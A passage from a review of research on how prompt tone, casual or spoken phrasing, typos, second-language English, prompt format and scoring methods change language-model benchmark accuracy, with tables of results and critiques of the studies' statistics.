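Very polite prompts got significantly less accurate answers than neutral ones in 2025 (p = 0.002) and significantly more accurate answers in 2026 (p = 0.023). OpenAI may have changed the model in between, but the contradiction also shows that such p-values are weak evidence when the sample consists of repeated runs.

Older models gave mixed results too. Dobariya and Kumar describe tests by Yin and colleagues (2024), in which the rudest prompts lowered the accuracy of GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 70B. GPT-4 scored 76.5% with the rudest of eight prompts and 75.8% with the politest.

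#### A larger test

Cai, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Tone Change the Answer?*, used some of the same openings with 1,446 questions from six MMLU subjects. They tested GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 4 Scout, averaged ten runs of each question, and compared the tones question by question. This avoids the main problem with the first study.

Three models, six subjects and three pairs of tones gave 54 comparisons. Four were statistically significant, though chance alone would produce about three. The largest difference was in philosophy, where Llama scored 3.2 points higher with neutral prompts than with very rude ones.

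In the 36 comparisons that involved very rude prompts, the more polite prompt scored higher in 27, the very rude one scored higher in 5, and 4 were ties. Each very rude score appears in two comparisons, so they aren't independent, but they suggest that insults lower accuracy slightly, perhaps by a point. Very polite prompts did no better than neutral ones overall.

Cai and colleagues write in their abstract that the significant effects appear only in humanities subjects, which is true when each subject is analysed separately. But when they combined the three science subjects, GPT-4o mini did significantly better with very polite prompts than with very rude ones, by 1.4 points.

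#### Threats and flattery

In their follow-up, Dobariya and Kumar also used ten questions from each of MMLU's 57 subjects and added two extreme tones, threatening and flattering. One threatening prompt began "If you don't get this question right, I will destroy you." The flattering prompts called the model the smartest the user had ever known, or humanity's greatest invention. The table shows average accuracy in percent over ten runs.

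| Model | Flattering | Very polite | Polite | Neutral | Rude | Very rude | Threatening |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 80.8 | 81.0 | 81.0 | 81.3 | 81.0 | 81.2 | 79.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 60.5 | 72.6 | 73.0 | 70.9 | 72.5 | 67.0 | 64.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 89.8 | 90.0 | 89.9 | 89.4 | 90.3 | 90.0 | 90.7 |
| GPT-5-nano | 78.1 | 80.3 | 81.1 | 82.4 | 79.8 | 78.0 | 71.2 |

No model's score varied by more than 2.6 points across prompts ranging from very polite to rude. The wider spreads, 12.5 points for Flash Lite and 11.1 for GPT-5-nano, come from more extreme tones.

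These large drops are probably real. An 11-point drop on this test amounts to more than 60 questions, too many to blame on an unlucky choice of questions. Flash Lite also gave practically the same answers in every run, so the researchers compared its results question by question. Compared with neutral prompts, flattery lowered its score by 10.4 points, threats by 6.7 and very rude prompts by 3.9. All three drops were statistically significant. The three milder tones made no significant difference.

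The small differences are more doubtful. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored highest when the prompt included a threat, but by only 1.3 points, or seven or eight questions, and the researchers again calculated significance from repeated runs.

Dobariya and Kumar suggest that an extreme tone switches the model into a different mode of reasoning. They call this speculative, but they found that Flash Lite's response times varied by up to 40% between tones. Scoring and prompt length are other possible explanations. The program searched each reply for a letter, so a reply that contained only an objection to the threat would probably have counted as wrong. The flattering openings were also several times longer than the polite ones.

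#### "Please" and "I order you"

A single polite word can greatly change a model's accuracy on one question while barely changing its score on a whole test. *Prompting Science Report 1* (Meincke, Mollick and colleagues, 2025), from the Wharton School, tested GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini on the 198 questions in GPQA Diamond. One set of prompts began "Please answer the following question" and another began "I order you to answer the following question". Each model answered every question 100 times with each opening, at temperature 0.

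On individual questions, GPT-4o's accuracy with the two openings differed by up to 61 points in one direction and 63 in the other. Chance can't easily explain gaps this large. With 100 independent answers to each version, the largest difference expected by chance across the 198 questions would be only around 20 points. That estimate is rough because runs at temperature 0 are not really independent, but 60 points is far above it.

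The differences mostly cancelled out. If we count a 61-point difference as 0.61 of a question, the ten largest differences in one direction add up to 3.2 questions and the ten largest in the other to 4.0. Together, these 20 questions change the total score by 0.4 points.

To compare "please" with "I order" over the whole test, Meincke and colleagues counted how many questions each model got right at least 51, 90 or 100 times out of 100. Only one of the six comparisons was statistically significant. GPT-4o mini got about 6% more of the questions right at least 51 times with "please" than with "I order". GPT-4o did slightly better with "I order" on the same measure, but the difference was not significant.

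When two answers are almost equally likely, adding "please" can change which one the model gives, even if the word has no special meaning. This could explain why the effects are large but have no consistent direction. If so, finding that politeness helps with one question is very little evidence that it will help with the next.

The instruction about answer format mattered more than tone. When the researchers stopped telling the models to begin with "The correct answer is", the share of questions answered correctly all 100 times fell by 8.6 percentage points for GPT-4o and 12.1 for GPT-4o mini. But the share answered correctly most of the time hardly changed. The instruction seems to have made the answers more consistent, or easier for the scoring program to read, without giving the models more knowledge.

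All these prompts were in English. The effect of giving an order may differ in other languages, as it did in *Imperative Interference*.

### Questions as people would say them

Casual language changes more of a prompt than an added "please" does. In *Should We Type or Talk to LLM Agents?*, Hu, Segura and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when people speak their questions instead of typing them. Rather than use recordings, they had Qwen2.5 7B rewrite test questions as formal or casual speech. Five open models of 7 to 14 billion parameters then answered them. The questions came from six benchmarks covering school maths, programming, science and common misconceptions.

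One question began "Miguel uses 2 pads of paper a week." The formal version added "So" and spelled out the numbers. The casual version began "um, so, like, if Miguel, uh, uses two pads of paper" and continued as one long sentence.

The researchers tested casual speech with five models on six benchmarks. Accuracy fell significantly in 21 of the 30 results and rose in one. The researchers also changed single features of the questions to see which ones mattered. The table shows the average change in accuracy over all models and benchmarks.

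| Version of the question | Change in points |
|---|---|
| Written, with half of the small words dropped | −0.2 |
| Written, without capitals or punctuation | −1.8 |
| Written, with fillers added | −2.6 |
| Formal speech | −2.5 |
| Casual speech | −4.6 |
| Casual speech, with fillers removed | −4.8 |
| Casual speech, reworded more tightly in the same order | −4.5 |
| Casual speech, compressed into a succinct question | −15.3 |

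Adding fillers such as "um" and "you know" to a written question lowered accuracy, but removing them from casual speech didn't raise it, so something else in casual speech must also lower accuracy. Natural fillers may lower accuracy by less than the 2.6 points, because the program inserted fillers mechanically, in places where few speakers would pause. In the question about Miguel, for example, it put "like" between "30" and "sheets".

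#### Run-on sentences

The remaining problem seems to be how casual speech joins facts together. The written questions averaged 2.4 full stops and 2.2 commas, while the casual ones averaged 0.8 full stops and 18.3 commas. Hu and colleagues read 20 maths problems that Llama 3.1 8B solved in the written version and got wrong in the casual one. In 11, the model misunderstood what a fact applied to or left it out, and in 5 it lost track of the final question. None of the 20 mistakes was in the arithmetic.

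For example, one problem says that a DVD can be played 1,000 times before it breaks, and asks how many plays are left on two DVDs that people have already played 356 and 135 times. From the written version, Llama correctly calculated

$$(1000 - 356) + (1000 - 135) = 1509$$

In the casual version, the same fact came in the middle of a chain of clauses, and Llama applied the limit to the two DVDs together:

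$$1000 - (356 + 135) = 509$$

A human listener could make the same mistake. This limits what the result shows about prompt sensitivity, because a rewrite that makes a fact ambiguous changes more than the register.

#### Why the succinct versions did worst

Some dictation software uses a language model to tidy up what the user said. The succinct rewrites imitate this. They lowered accuracy far more than casual speech did, by 23 to 26 points on the maths benchmarks.

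A judge model accepted only 73% of the succinct rewrites as equivalent to the original question, compared with 89% of the casual ones and 94% of the formal ones. Counting only the accepted rewrites, the loss fell from about 24% of the original score to 15%.

Even the 15% probably includes some changes of meaning. The judge was Qwen2.5 7B, the same small model that wrote the rewrites. The researchers read 20 failures that the judge had accepted and found three where the rewrite had changed the meaning.

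These results matter for anyone who shortens prompts automatically. The succinct versions were 38% shorter than the written questions, and they often lost or rearranged the facts in them. By contrast, dropping half of the articles and prepositions barely reduced accuracy. Razzhigaev and colleagues found larger losses from removing such words, but they also removed punctuation.

Hu and colleagues propose that accuracy depends on how many of the question's original tokens a rewrite keeps. Across 18 types of rewrite, the share of tokens kept correlated strongly with the change in accuracy (0.79). But a rewrite that replaces more words is also more likely to change the meaning, so the correlation doesn't show that the tokens themselves cause the change in accuracy.

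### Typos and second-language English

A few typos have little effect on accuracy. In further tests with two models, Hu and colleagues found that accuracy stayed flat until about 12% of the words contained an error, then fell quickly. In the worst cases, when every word had an error, accuracy on the GSM8K maths problems fell by 30 to 40 points. Errors did more harm when they were concentrated in fewer words. Three errors in each of a fifth of the words lowered accuracy about twice as much as one error in each of half the words, probably because a word with a single error is still recognisable.

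Reasoning before answering seems to help with typos but not much with casual speech. When letters were randomly replaced, Qwen3 8B lost 7.3 points on GSM8K with its thinking mode off and had no measurable loss with it on. With thinking on, the loss from casual speech only fell from 6.4 to 5.5 points, and the loss from succinct rewrites grew from 27 to 33.5. Thinking for longer can help a model work out a misspelt word but not recover a fact that the rewrite left out. This comparison used one small model and 164 questions, so the figures are uncertain.

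People who write in a second language often make both grammatical mistakes and typos. Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Individual and Combined Effects of English as a Second Language and Typos*, tested these separately and together. They used one program to rewrite questions as beginners from eight language backgrounds might phrase them, and another to add typos at three rates. The table shows accuracy on MMLU in percent. Typos are at the highest rate, and results for second-language English are averaged over the eight backgrounds.

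| Model | Standard English | Typos | Second-language English | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 85.7 | 80.8 | 70.4 | 66.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 83.6 | 77.3 | 67.2 | 62.7 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 69.2 | 62.6 | 56.4 | 50.9 |

Second-language English lowered scores by 13 to 16 points, much more than typos did. Typos lowered GPT-5.2's score by less than 1 point at the lowest typo rate and by 5 points at the highest.

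#### Do the two effects add up?

To see whether typos do more or less harm when the English is already poor, Liu and colleagues calculated

$$\delta = (\Delta_{\text{second language}} + \Delta_{\text{typos}}) - \Delta_{\text{both}}$$

where each Δ is the drop from the score in standard English. A positive δ means that the combined drop is smaller than the sum of the separate ones. For GPT-5.2, the table gives (15.3 + 4.9) − 19.7, or 0.5 points, so the two effects almost exactly add up.

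The paper reports a δ of about 11 points for GPT-5.2 on this benchmark, which doesn't fit its accuracy figures. Its large δ for Llama 3 8B depends on a suspicious baseline. Llama's score in standard English is 69.2%, identical to Qwen's, and it falls by 10.5 points at the lowest typo rate. When the English is already non-standard, the same typos lower its score by only about 1 point. If the baseline is a mistake, most of the interaction between typos and non-standard English disappears.

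#### Is the language or the lost information to blame?

A loss of 15 points is surprisingly large for a model like GPT-5.2, and some of it may come from the rewriting. The software imitated the lowest level of English on the European CEFR scale. MMLU includes questions in law and medicine, and putting a precise question into beginner's English could easily remove a distinction that the answer depends on.

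The results across models are what we'd expect if the rewriting had made a fixed share of the questions unanswerable. GPT-5.2, DeepSeek and Qwen each lost between 18% and 20% of their original score, even though they differ greatly in ability, and every model did best on questions from the imitated French speakers. But the models could also share a weakness with the same kinds of grammar. The researchers would need to have people answer the rewritten questions to tell which explanation is right.

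Typos did the most harm on IFEval, which uses fixed rules to check whether a reply follows instructions. At the highest rate, typos lowered GPT-5.2's score from 78% to 53%, while second-language English lowered it to 64%. DeepSeek's score fell 19 points with typos and less than 1 point with second-language English. Some IFEval prompts ask for a particular keyword, so a typo in that word may change what the user is asking for.

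### Errors in the instruction alone

The studies above added errors to the questions. A mistake in the instruction should matter less if the rest of the prompt makes the task obvious. Schmidtová, Bafna and colleagues (2025) tested this with translation in *How Important is 'Perfect' English for Machine Translation Prompts?* They added errors to four instructions but left the language names and the text to translate unchanged. One misspelt instruction began "Tranzlate dhiss", and a casual one asked for a version of the text in the other language "pls".

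Across six models, translation scores fell most consistently with random character changes and phonetic misspellings. The correlation between a prompt's similarity to the original and the translation score was 0.77 for random character changes, 0.75 for phonetic misspellings, 0.44 for casual wording, and 0.18 for the simple or awkward phrasing of a language learner. One of the four instructions worked better with the learner phrasing. These correlations measure how consistently scores fell as prompts departed further from the original, but not how far they fell.

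The translations themselves often stayed much the same. When Schmidtová and colleagues read the lowest-scoring outputs, they found that most models had added something the instruction didn't ask for, such as an introduction, an explanation or a copy of the source text. Some had translated into the wrong language. A person could ignore an introduction, but it lowers the translation's automatic score.

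Models sometimes produced a valid translation even when people couldn't read the instruction, presumably because the two language names and the sentence to translate were enough of a hint. The choice between the four original instructions affected the scores more than most realistic errors did. Someone with imperfect English therefore gains more from trying another instruction than from correcting every mistake.

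### Casual questions in search systems

Many AI systems search a collection of documents and add the results to the prompt before the model answers (retrieval-augmented generation). A common kind of search model turns the question and each passage into a list of numbers, then picks the passages whose lists are closest to the question's. Casual phrases change the question's list even if they add nothing to its meaning.

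Cao, Bhandari and colleagues (2025), in *Out of Style*, tested such systems with reworded questions. For example, they changed "Who is the author of Dolores Claiborne?" to "Hey, do you happen to know who wrote Dolores Claiborne? I'm kinda curious!" On MS MARCO, a collection of real web searches, one search model's score for finding the answer in its top five passages fell from 0.25 to about 0.15 with casual wording, and a newer model's score fell from 0.40 to 0.34.

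The final answers got worse too. With the newer search model, the average score of nine language models fell by 7% to 19% of its original value, depending on the collection. But casual wording made barely any difference when the models answered without documents, so most of the harm came from the search. Part of it came from the scoring method, which checked whether the reply contained the exact answer. For the largest model on MS MARCO, the loss was 21% with this method and 4% when a judge model graded the answers.

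Polite wording lowered the search score less, by an average of 6.5%. Typos and automatic translation into Afrikaans and back lowered it by 18% to 20%. The casual questions were on average 14 tokens longer than the originals, so some of their effect may be due to length, but the translated questions were slightly shorter than the originals and did worse overall.

When questions were reworded, the right passages often stayed in the results but moved further down the list. Cao and colleagues recovered part of the loss by adding a second model to re-sort the results, which improved the search by 17% for reworded questions and 7% for the originals.

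### Is informality itself the problem?

Models may do best with language that resembles their training data, whether formal or casual, which could explain all these results. The web contains plenty of casual writing, so this would explain why casual wording did little harm when models answered from memory, and why learner-like phrasing did little harm in translation prompts.

Realistic errors should then do less damage than artificial ones, because models have seen them before. The evidence supports this, although the differences are small. In Hu and colleagues' tests, hitting a neighbouring key lowered scores by 3.1 points, and replacing a letter at random lowered them by 3.6. In the translation experiment, random character changes also did more harm than most realistic errors. Schmidtová and colleagues cite related work by Gonen and colleagues, who found that prompts tend to work better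 when the model assigns their text a higher probability.

Familiarity can't be the whole explanation. Hu and colleagues found that the probability a model assigned to a question's text did not predict whether it would answer correctly. McCoy and colleagues found that unusual input affected accuracy less than unusual output. The succinct questions, which got the least accurate answers, were in ordinary textbook English. When a question requires reasoning, complete and clearly separated facts seem to matter more than formal wording.

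### Medical advice

Changes in style would be especially worrying if they affected medical advice. For *The MedPerturb Dataset*, Gourabathina, Hao and colleagues (2025) had Llama 3 8B add either hedges such as "maybe" and "kind of", or exclamations and intensifiers such as "wow" and "really", to 100 patient cases. Four models, including GPT-4 and the medical model Palmyra-Med, then answered three questions about each case: whether the patient should manage at home, whether they should come to a clinic, and whether they needed a test, referral or other medical resource.

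The researchers concluded that style affected the models' advice more than clinicians' advice. The clinicians were 36 medical students, who often disagreed with each other. No student saw two versions of the same case, so comparing versions also meant comparing different students.

A bigger problem is how Gourabathina and colleagues measured consistency. They used mutual information, which is how much the answer to the original case tells us about the answer to the reworded one:

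$$\text{MI} = \sum_{a,b} P(a,b)\,\log \frac{P(a,b)}{P(a)\,P(b)}$$

Here *a* and *b* are the yes-or-no answers to the original and reworded cases. The measure can only be high if yes and no are both reasonably common, but the models almost never recommended managing at home and almost always recommended tests or other resources.

Suppose a model recommends managing at home in 2% of cases and never changes its advice when the style changes. Its mutual information is only 0.14 bits. Now suppose students recommend it in 40% of cases and change a fifth of their answers, equally often in each direction. Their mutual information is 0.26 bits, so by this measure they would look more consistent than the model.

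The share of answers that change would be a better measure than mutual information. The researchers used it in another experiment, in which GPT-4 turned cases into dialogues and summaries. The students changed their recommendations more often than the models did. Style may still affect medical advice, but lower mutual information is not good evidence that it affects models more than people.

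## Which tasks, models and scoring methods show the largest effects?

The scoring method often affects measured sensitivity more than the task or the model does. A simple scoring rule can make a model look very sensitive to its prompt when only the phrasing of its correct answers has changed. With better scoring, average results vary much less, although individual answers still change. The remaining effects are largest for code, open-ended writing and questions the model is unsure about.

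### Rules and judges

Besides matching strings or comparing the probabilities of the answer options (a probability rule), rule-based scoring can count the words that a free-text reply shares with the correct answer. A common version is the F1 score,

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P + R}$$

where *P* is the share of the reply's words that appear in the correct answer and *R* is the share of the correct answer's words that appear in the reply. If the correct answer is "50 years" and the model writes "Fifty years", *P* and *R* are both 0.5, so a correct reply gets half marks. A judge model that sees the question, the correct answer and the reply should give it full marks.

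In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua and colleagues scored the same seven models with both methods. The models, all from 2024 and 2025, answered questions from six benchmarks, each with 12 templates. The multiple-choice templates differed in their instructions, in how they labelled the options and in how they asked for the answer. One told the model to write "I have chosen option" followed by its choice, while another ended with "Response:".

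With a probability rule, Gemma 2 9B's accuracy on ARC-Challenge ranged from 25% to 90% across the templates, with a standard deviation of 28 points. With Gemini 2.0 Flash as the judge, the standard deviation was 0.5 points and the average was 90%. Guessing gets about 25%, so the probability rule's score with the worst template was no better than chance. This is probably because some templates ask for a full sentence. If the model is about to write "I have chosen option B", the probabilities of "A" and "B" as the next token are a poor measure of which option it will choose.

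The paper also gives a range of 17 points for Gemma under the judge, which can't be right. Twelve scores with a range of *R* have a standard deviation of at least

$$\frac{R}{\sqrt{24}}$$

and they only get that low if the other ten scores are exactly halfway between the extremes. A range of 17 points would therefore need a standard deviation of at least 3.5. If the reported 0.5 is correct, the range was at most 2.4 points.

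#### Rankings

The researchers also checked whether different templates put the models in the same order. They used Spearman's rank correlation,

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d_k^2}{K(K^2 - 1)}$$

where *K* is the number of models and *d<sub>k</sub>* is the difference between model *k*'s ranks with the two templates. Identical orders give 1, and unrelated orders give 0 on average. With four models, swapping two neighbours gives 1 − 12/60, or 0.8. The table shows the average over all pairs of templates, with the same models marked both ways in each row.

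| Benchmark | Models | Rule-based scoring | Judge model |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 4 | 0.30 | 0.92 |
| OpenbookQA (school science) | 4 | 0.42 | 0.74 |
| GPQA Diamond | 4 | 0.15 | 0.50 |
| NarrativeQA (questions about stories) | 4 | 0.59 | 0.87 |
| MATH (competition maths) | 7 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 7 | – | 0.81 |

The judge made the rankings more stable on every benchmark except MATH, where they were already stable. But on GPQA Diamond the four models still often changed rank. All four are small, and GPQA is hard, so their scores may have been too close to rank reliably.

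On MATH, rule-based scoring was about as stable as the judge. The rule used algebra software to recognise different ways of writing the same expression. The judge also made the scores of two older models more stable. For Llama 2 7B, it cut the standard deviation from 14.1 points to 1.8 and raised average accuracy from 37% to 56%. So the stability comes at least partly from better scoring, not just better models.

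Some templates also changed the register. For NarrativeQA, one was written in the style of a fairy tale, with an instruction to answer "kindly and briefly", and another in the style of a military briefing. The judge's average scores also varied little across these templates.

### When a score mostly measures format

Reasoning models are harder to score because they write so much before answering. Manik and Wang (2026), in *Unified Deployment-Aware Evaluation of Open Reasoning Language Models*, gave seven open models the same tests and marked them with strict rules. Under these rules, Phi-4-Reasoning scored 30% on ARC-Challenge and 4% on the GSM8K maths problems. When a more lenient program searched the whole reply for an answer, the model's scores rose to 85% and 45%.

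The strict rule found no answer in 96% of the GSM8K replies. The researchers attribute this to the model not giving a final answer in the required form. But they also limited replies to 512 tokens, or roughly 2,000 characters of English, and the replies averaged about that length, so most of them probably hit the limit before the model finished reasoning.

A faulty test can also make a model look too good. Phi-4-Reasoning scored nearly 100% on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, but Manik and Wang noticed that option A was the correct answer to all 500 questions. After they shuffled the options and corrected the prompt and the scoring rule, the model scored between 0.6% and 10%, depending on the prompt. Always choosing A would have scored 24% on the shuffled questions. The drop alone doesn't show that the model is extremely sensitive to the order of the options, and neither result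 reveals much about what it knows.

Another experiment compared two ways of asking for an answer on ARC-Challenge. Four models averaged 58% when the prompt told them to give only the answer, and 89% when it allowed a few short steps of reasoning and asked for the answer on a separate last line. Using a different program to extract answers from the same replies gave 73% and 92%, which shrinks the gap from 31 points to 19. Much of the remaining gap could come from the reasoning itself, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of wording.

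Strict scoring is sometimes the right choice, such as when a developer's software can only read a single letter and can't use a paragraph explaining the right answer. But strict scoring tests whether the model follows a format, so a low score doesn't show that the model lacks the knowledge.

### How far to trust the judge

Judge models make mistakes too, but marking an answer against a known solution seems to be easy for them. Hua and colleagues had three students mark 600 replies from each benchmark, then measured agreement between the students' majority verdict and the judge's with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Kappa was 0.98 on GPQA Diamond and 0.86 on MATH. It was only 0.67 on NarrativeQA, but the students agreed with each other about as much (0.69). Replacing Gemini with GPT-4o-mini as the judge changed every model's average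 score on ARC-Challenge by less than 1 point.

Judges are less dependable when there is no correct answer to compare with. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), two models chose the better of two replies, using two differently worded judging prompts. GPT-4o-mini's majority choice was the same with both prompts on eight of ten questions, and GPT-4.1-mini's on seven. Ten questions are too few for a precise estimate, and one prompt also added step-by-step instructions. Still, when an evaluation uses a judge, the wording of both the tested model's prompt and the judge's prompt can affect the result.

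### Steady averages and unsteady answers

The students' marks also show that a steady average can hide changes in individual answers. For 50 questions from each benchmark, they marked the replies to all 12 templates. On GPQA Diamond, Gemma 2 answered 48% of the questions correctly with some templates and incorrectly with others.

Hua and colleagues present these results as evidence that templates make little difference. Twelve matching results is in fact a demanding standard. Suppose that each reply has only a 5% chance of differing from the usual result for its question. The chance that all 12 replies have the usual result is

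$$0.95^{12} \approx 0.54$$

so even this fairly stable model would have a mixed record on almost half of the questions. From the paper's other measure of agreement, we can work out that two randomly chosen templates led to different marks on at most about 16% of the GPQA questions.

On ARC-Challenge, Gemma's average accuracy had a standard deviation of only half a point, so gains on some questions must have cancelled out losses on others. 86% of questions had the same result throughout, but the 14% that changed is still a lot for someone who only asks once. *Flaw or Artifact?* therefore gives good evidence that much of the reported variation in total scores comes from scoring, but not that wording has stopped affecting answers.

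### Differences between tasks

#### Data formats and code

*Does Prompt Formatting Have Any Impact on LLM Performance?* (He, Rungta and colleagues, 2024) tested OpenAI's older models on several kinds of task, with the same instructions written in plain text, Markdown, YAML and JSON. The table shows the spread across the four formats in percentage points.

| Task | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4, June 2023 | GPT-4 Turbo, November 2023 |
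|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 9.7 | 3.5 | 7.3 |
| Writing code (HumanEval) | 19.5 | 54.3 | 3.7 |
| Listing names in financial documents | 12.6 | 6.0 | 4.4 |
| Working out a function from examples | 10.7 | 4.5 | 0.6 |

GPT-4 solved 76% of the HumanEval problems when the prompt was in plain text but only 22% when it was in JSON. The 54-point spread arose because, with JSON, the model usually explained its reasoning and then stopped before writing any code. It is weak evidence about GPT-4's programming ability, but a user would still have received no program in those cases.

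According to the paper's abstract, GPT-3.5's results on a code translation task varied by up to 40%, but this doesn't match the paper's tables. GPT-3.5's scores for translating between programming languages differed by 7 to 12 points between prompt formats, or at most 18% of the lower score. The two GPT-4 models' scores differed by 7 to 15 points on these tasks, so they weren't clearly more stable.

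Plain-text prompts did worst in code translation for every model. Some of this may be due to the scoring metric, BLEU, which measures how many word sequences a translation shares with a reference version. Correct code scores lower if it uses different variable names or comes with an explanation.

The subject of a question seems to matter less than the kind of task. On MMLU, He and colleagues found that format had similar effects in the sciences, social sciences and humanities. In Cai and colleagues' tests, the effects of tone were too small and irregular to show that any one group of subjects was more sensitive than the others.

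#### Multiple choice and classification

Results on multiple-choice questions also vary with the wording of the options. *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?* (2026) reports that rewording only the wrong options lowered accuracy on ARC-Easy, a test of easier science questions, by about 12% to 13% for models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters. Perhaps the rewording made some wrong options sound more natural, and so more probable. The paper finds smaller but still visible effects in frontier models.

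Classification tasks are particularly sensitive to prompt changes because the reply is often a single word or letter, with no partial credit. This may be why some of the most extreme results, including the largest spreads that Sclar and colleagues found, come from classification. But the typical spreads they found were far smaller, so classification isn't always fragile.

#### Measuring one question at a time

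Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *ProSA*, measured sensitivity on each question instead of comparing total scores. They wrote 12 prompts for each of four benchmarks. Some were plain, while others gave the model a role, made an emotional appeal or added requirements for the output. For each question, they calculated how often the result differed between two of the prompts. If *k* of the 12 replies are right, this is

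$$S = \frac{k(12 - k)}{66}$$

because there are 66 pairs of prompts and *k*(12 − *k*) of them have one right and one wrong reply. A question with 11 right replies scores 0.17 and one with nine scores 0.41. A model's sensitivity on a benchmark is the average over all questions.

On tests of everyday knowledge, school science and programming, more accurate models tended to be less sensitive. On MATH, all eight open models did poorly and were somewhat sensitive. Qwen1.5 14B was stable on the everyday knowledge questions but the most sensitive of the eight on MATH, so a model that is robust on one task may not be robust on another.

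Adding solved examples made the Qwen1.5 models less sensitive, and the first example helped most. On ARC-Challenge, sensitivity fell even though accuracy hardly improved, perhaps because the examples mainly clarified the form of the answer.

#### Open-ended writing

Zhuo and colleagues also tested requests with no single correct answer. GPT-4o and GPT-4 rewrote each request, and another version of GPT-4 scored the replies from 0 to 1 by comparing them with a reference reply. On the simpler requests in AlpacaEval, rewording changed a reply's score by an average of 0.01 to 0.04. On the harder requests in Arena Hard, it changed the score by about 0.25, almost as much as switching from Llama 3 70B to Llama 3 8B (0.275).

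That comparison sounds worse than it is, because some of the 0.25 is probably noise. The researchers didn't measure how much the score changes when a model answers the same Arena Hard request twice, or when the judge marks the same reply twice. The judge also chose between five grades 0.25 apart, so a slight difference in judgment can change a reply's score by 0.25.

Within Arena Hard, requests for scripts and data visualisations were among the most sensitive to wording, while those about business and computer problems were among the least. The researchers suggest that output varies less when a model draws on established knowledge than when it has to create something long. A long program also has more points at which the output can diverge.

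A newer test suggests that wording matters in creative tasks. *AlienBench* (2026) asked models to invent a creature from another planet, using six wordings that varied the verb (such as "imagine" or "picture") and the noun (such as "creature" or "organism"). Judge models scored how far the creatures departed from life on Earth. Correlations between the model rankings from each pair of wordings ranged from 0.58 to 0.97, with a median of 0.75.

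So a judge doesn't guarantee stable rankings when the task is open-ended. But each model wrote only ten replies to each new wording, so chance may explain some of the changes in ranking. The wordings may also differ slightly in meaning, since "organism" could suggest a plant or a microbe, while "creature" usually suggests an animal.

### Differences between models

#### Are larger models steadier?

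Larger models are often less sensitive, with many exceptions. In Zhuo and colleagues' tests, Llama 3 70B was the least sensitive model overall, but the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen1.5 was about as sensitive as the 72-billion one. The larger Llama model also had no consistent advantage in Su and colleagues' delimiter tests.

Nor do stronger models always vary less. The table shows results on HumanEval with Zhuo and colleagues' 12 prompts.

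| Model | Average accuracy (%) | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 79.8 | 0.15 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 76.4 | 0.14 |
| Llama 3 70B | 70.8 | 0.07 |
| Qwen1.5 72B | 57.9 | 0.15 |
| Llama 3 8B | 54.7 | 0.10 |

GPT-4o was twice as sensitive as Llama 3 70B, partly because it often solved hard problems with some prompts but not others, while Llama tended to fail with every prompt. A model that is always wrong has a sensitivity score of zero, so low sensitivity is only desirable if accuracy is high.

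A model's confidence in its answer seems to predict its sensitivity to rewording better than its size does. Zhuo and colleagues measured the probability that three models gave to their preferred option on everyday knowledge questions, and found it was highest on the questions where rewording made no difference. This fits how models choose tokens, since a small edit can usually reverse only a narrow lead in probability. It also helps explain why sensitivity varies so much between tasks, because a model may be confident on one and close to guessing on another.

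#### Reasoning models on a law school test

Recent reasoning models can be very stable across prompts on questions that are easy for them. In *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score*, Ku (2026) gave eight reasoning models 1,037 questions from the Law School Admission Test (LSAT), which American law schools use to select students. A minimal prompt asked for the answer. An expert prompt told the model that it was an LSAT instructor with a perfect score and gave it a method for solving the question. A letter-only prompt told the model to reply with only one letter, though it could still reason before replying. The table shows accuracy in percent.

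| Model | Minimal | Expert | Letter only | Comparisons showing equivalence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 98.8 | 98.6 | 98.6 | 9 of 9 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 97.9 | 98.0 | 97.8 | 9 of 9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 98.6 | 97.8 | 98.2 | 8 of 9 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 97.7 | 97.7 | 97.9 | 8 of 9 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 97.2 | 96.5 | 97.0 | 5 of 9 |
| QwQ 32B | 93.2 | 93.3 | 93.2 | 4 of 9 |
| DeepSeek-R1 Distill Llama 8B | 63.2 | 61.7 | 62.7 | 0 of 9 |
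| DeepSeek-R1 Distill 7B | 56.7 | 57.9 | 56.6 | 0 of 9 |

No model's overall accuracy differed significantly between the prompts, even though the prompts differ much more than a typical rewording. The only significant difference within a section was that Gemini 2.5 Pro did slightly worse on logical reasoning with the expert prompt. With 16 pairings of model and section, a result that strong would occur by chance about 13% of the time.

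#### What equivalence testing adds

A non-significant difference doesn't show that two prompts work equally well, because the test may have been too small to detect a difference. Equivalence testing checks whether the data rule out a difference large enough to matter in either direction. Ku set that limit at 2 points, so two prompts count as equivalent if the 90% confidence interval for their difference lies entirely between −2 and 2.

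Whether a model passes depends heavily on how many of its answers change. If *b* questions are right only with one version of a prompt and *c* only with the other, the standard error of the difference over *n* questions is roughly

$$\frac{\sqrt{b + c}}{n}$$

Ku reports these counts for another change, shuffling the answer options. GPT-5 got three questions right only in the original order and two only in the shuffled order. These counts give a standard error of 0.2 points and an interval of about 0.4 points on either side of the measured difference, well inside the limit.

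For the 7-billion-parameter model, the counts were 150 and 158, so its total score changed by less than 1 point even though almost a third of the questions switched between right and wrong. The standard error was 1.7 points and the interval extended 2.8 points each way, so the model would have failed the equivalence test even if its two scores had been identical. Its zero out of nine therefore means that the data were too noisy to show whether the prompts had different effects.

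The new order probably didn't cause most of the switches. When Ku asked each question five times without changing it, the 7-billion-parameter model gave the same answer every time on only 35% of questions, compared with 93% for GPT-5.

Such noise can produce a statistically significant result in a small test. In April 2025, the 8-billion-parameter model scored 53% on 77 questions with the minimal prompt and 70% with the letter-only prompt, a statistically significant difference. The difference disappeared on the larger set of 1,037 questions.

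#### Is the test too easy?

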